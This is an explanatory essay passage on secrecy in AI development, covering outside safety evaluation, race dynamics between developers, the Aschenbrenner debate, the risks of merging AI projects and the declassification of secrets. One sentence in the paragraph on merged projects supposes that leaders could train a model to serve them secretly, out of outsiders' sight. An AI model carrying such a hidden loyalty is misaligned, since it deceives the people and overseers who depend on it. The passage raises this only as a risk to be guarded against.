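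Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe, because they may not know how the company trained it. One reply is that theft is worse for safety, since a thief can run a model without the developer's precautions. Another is that companies can give vetted outsiders access to the training details, though each of them might leak what they learn. If 20 evaluators join a compartment of 50 people, 40 per cent more people know the secret.

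Companies could publish safety methods and keep the rest secret, but some methods improve both safety and capability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, made models better behaved and much more useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether companies should share or restrict most methods. They note that the answer may differ between a technique that improves medical reasoning and one that makes weapons easier to build, and may change as AI advances.

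People also disagree about how secrecy and leads affect rivalry. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled developers who can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The danger increased when the developers were more hostile and knew more about each other's progress. A developer with a comfortable lead can take precautions without falling behind, while one that knows a rival is close behind is tempted to skip them. Spying by either side would therefore tend to make the race more dangerous. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that a large lead can also be dangerous, because a hostile rival that is far behind may decide that recklessness is its only chance.

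*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's essays, argues that describing AI as a national security contest makes the dangerous race he fears more likely. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what governments will do once they understand the technology. Both claims can be true, since officials may reach that understanding partly by reading essays like his. Security measures don't depend on describing AI this way, though, because a company can protect its methods from all thieves without treating any country as an enemy.

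The objection about concentrated power applies most strongly to a single state project. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would remove the competitors who have the knowledge and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project's leaders might also train a model to serve them secretly, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice. Strictly limiting what each employee knows inside a company could create a similar danger, because few employees would know how the whole model was made.

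Aschenbrenner thinks private control would be worse than government control. He argues that without a government project, company executives might command the most powerful weapon in the world. He adds that courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. Forethought suggests other limits, such as letting many companies sell services based on the project's models, but warns that a powerful project could later abandon these limits.

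Secrecy can also outlast its purpose. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who studied American nuclear secrecy in *Restricted Data* (2021), warns that controls are slow to disappear. An AI company could reduce this risk by giving each secret a review date and lifting the restrictions once rivals have found the method. It could then concentrate its strictest measures on methods that might leak soon but that rivals would take a long time to discover on their own.
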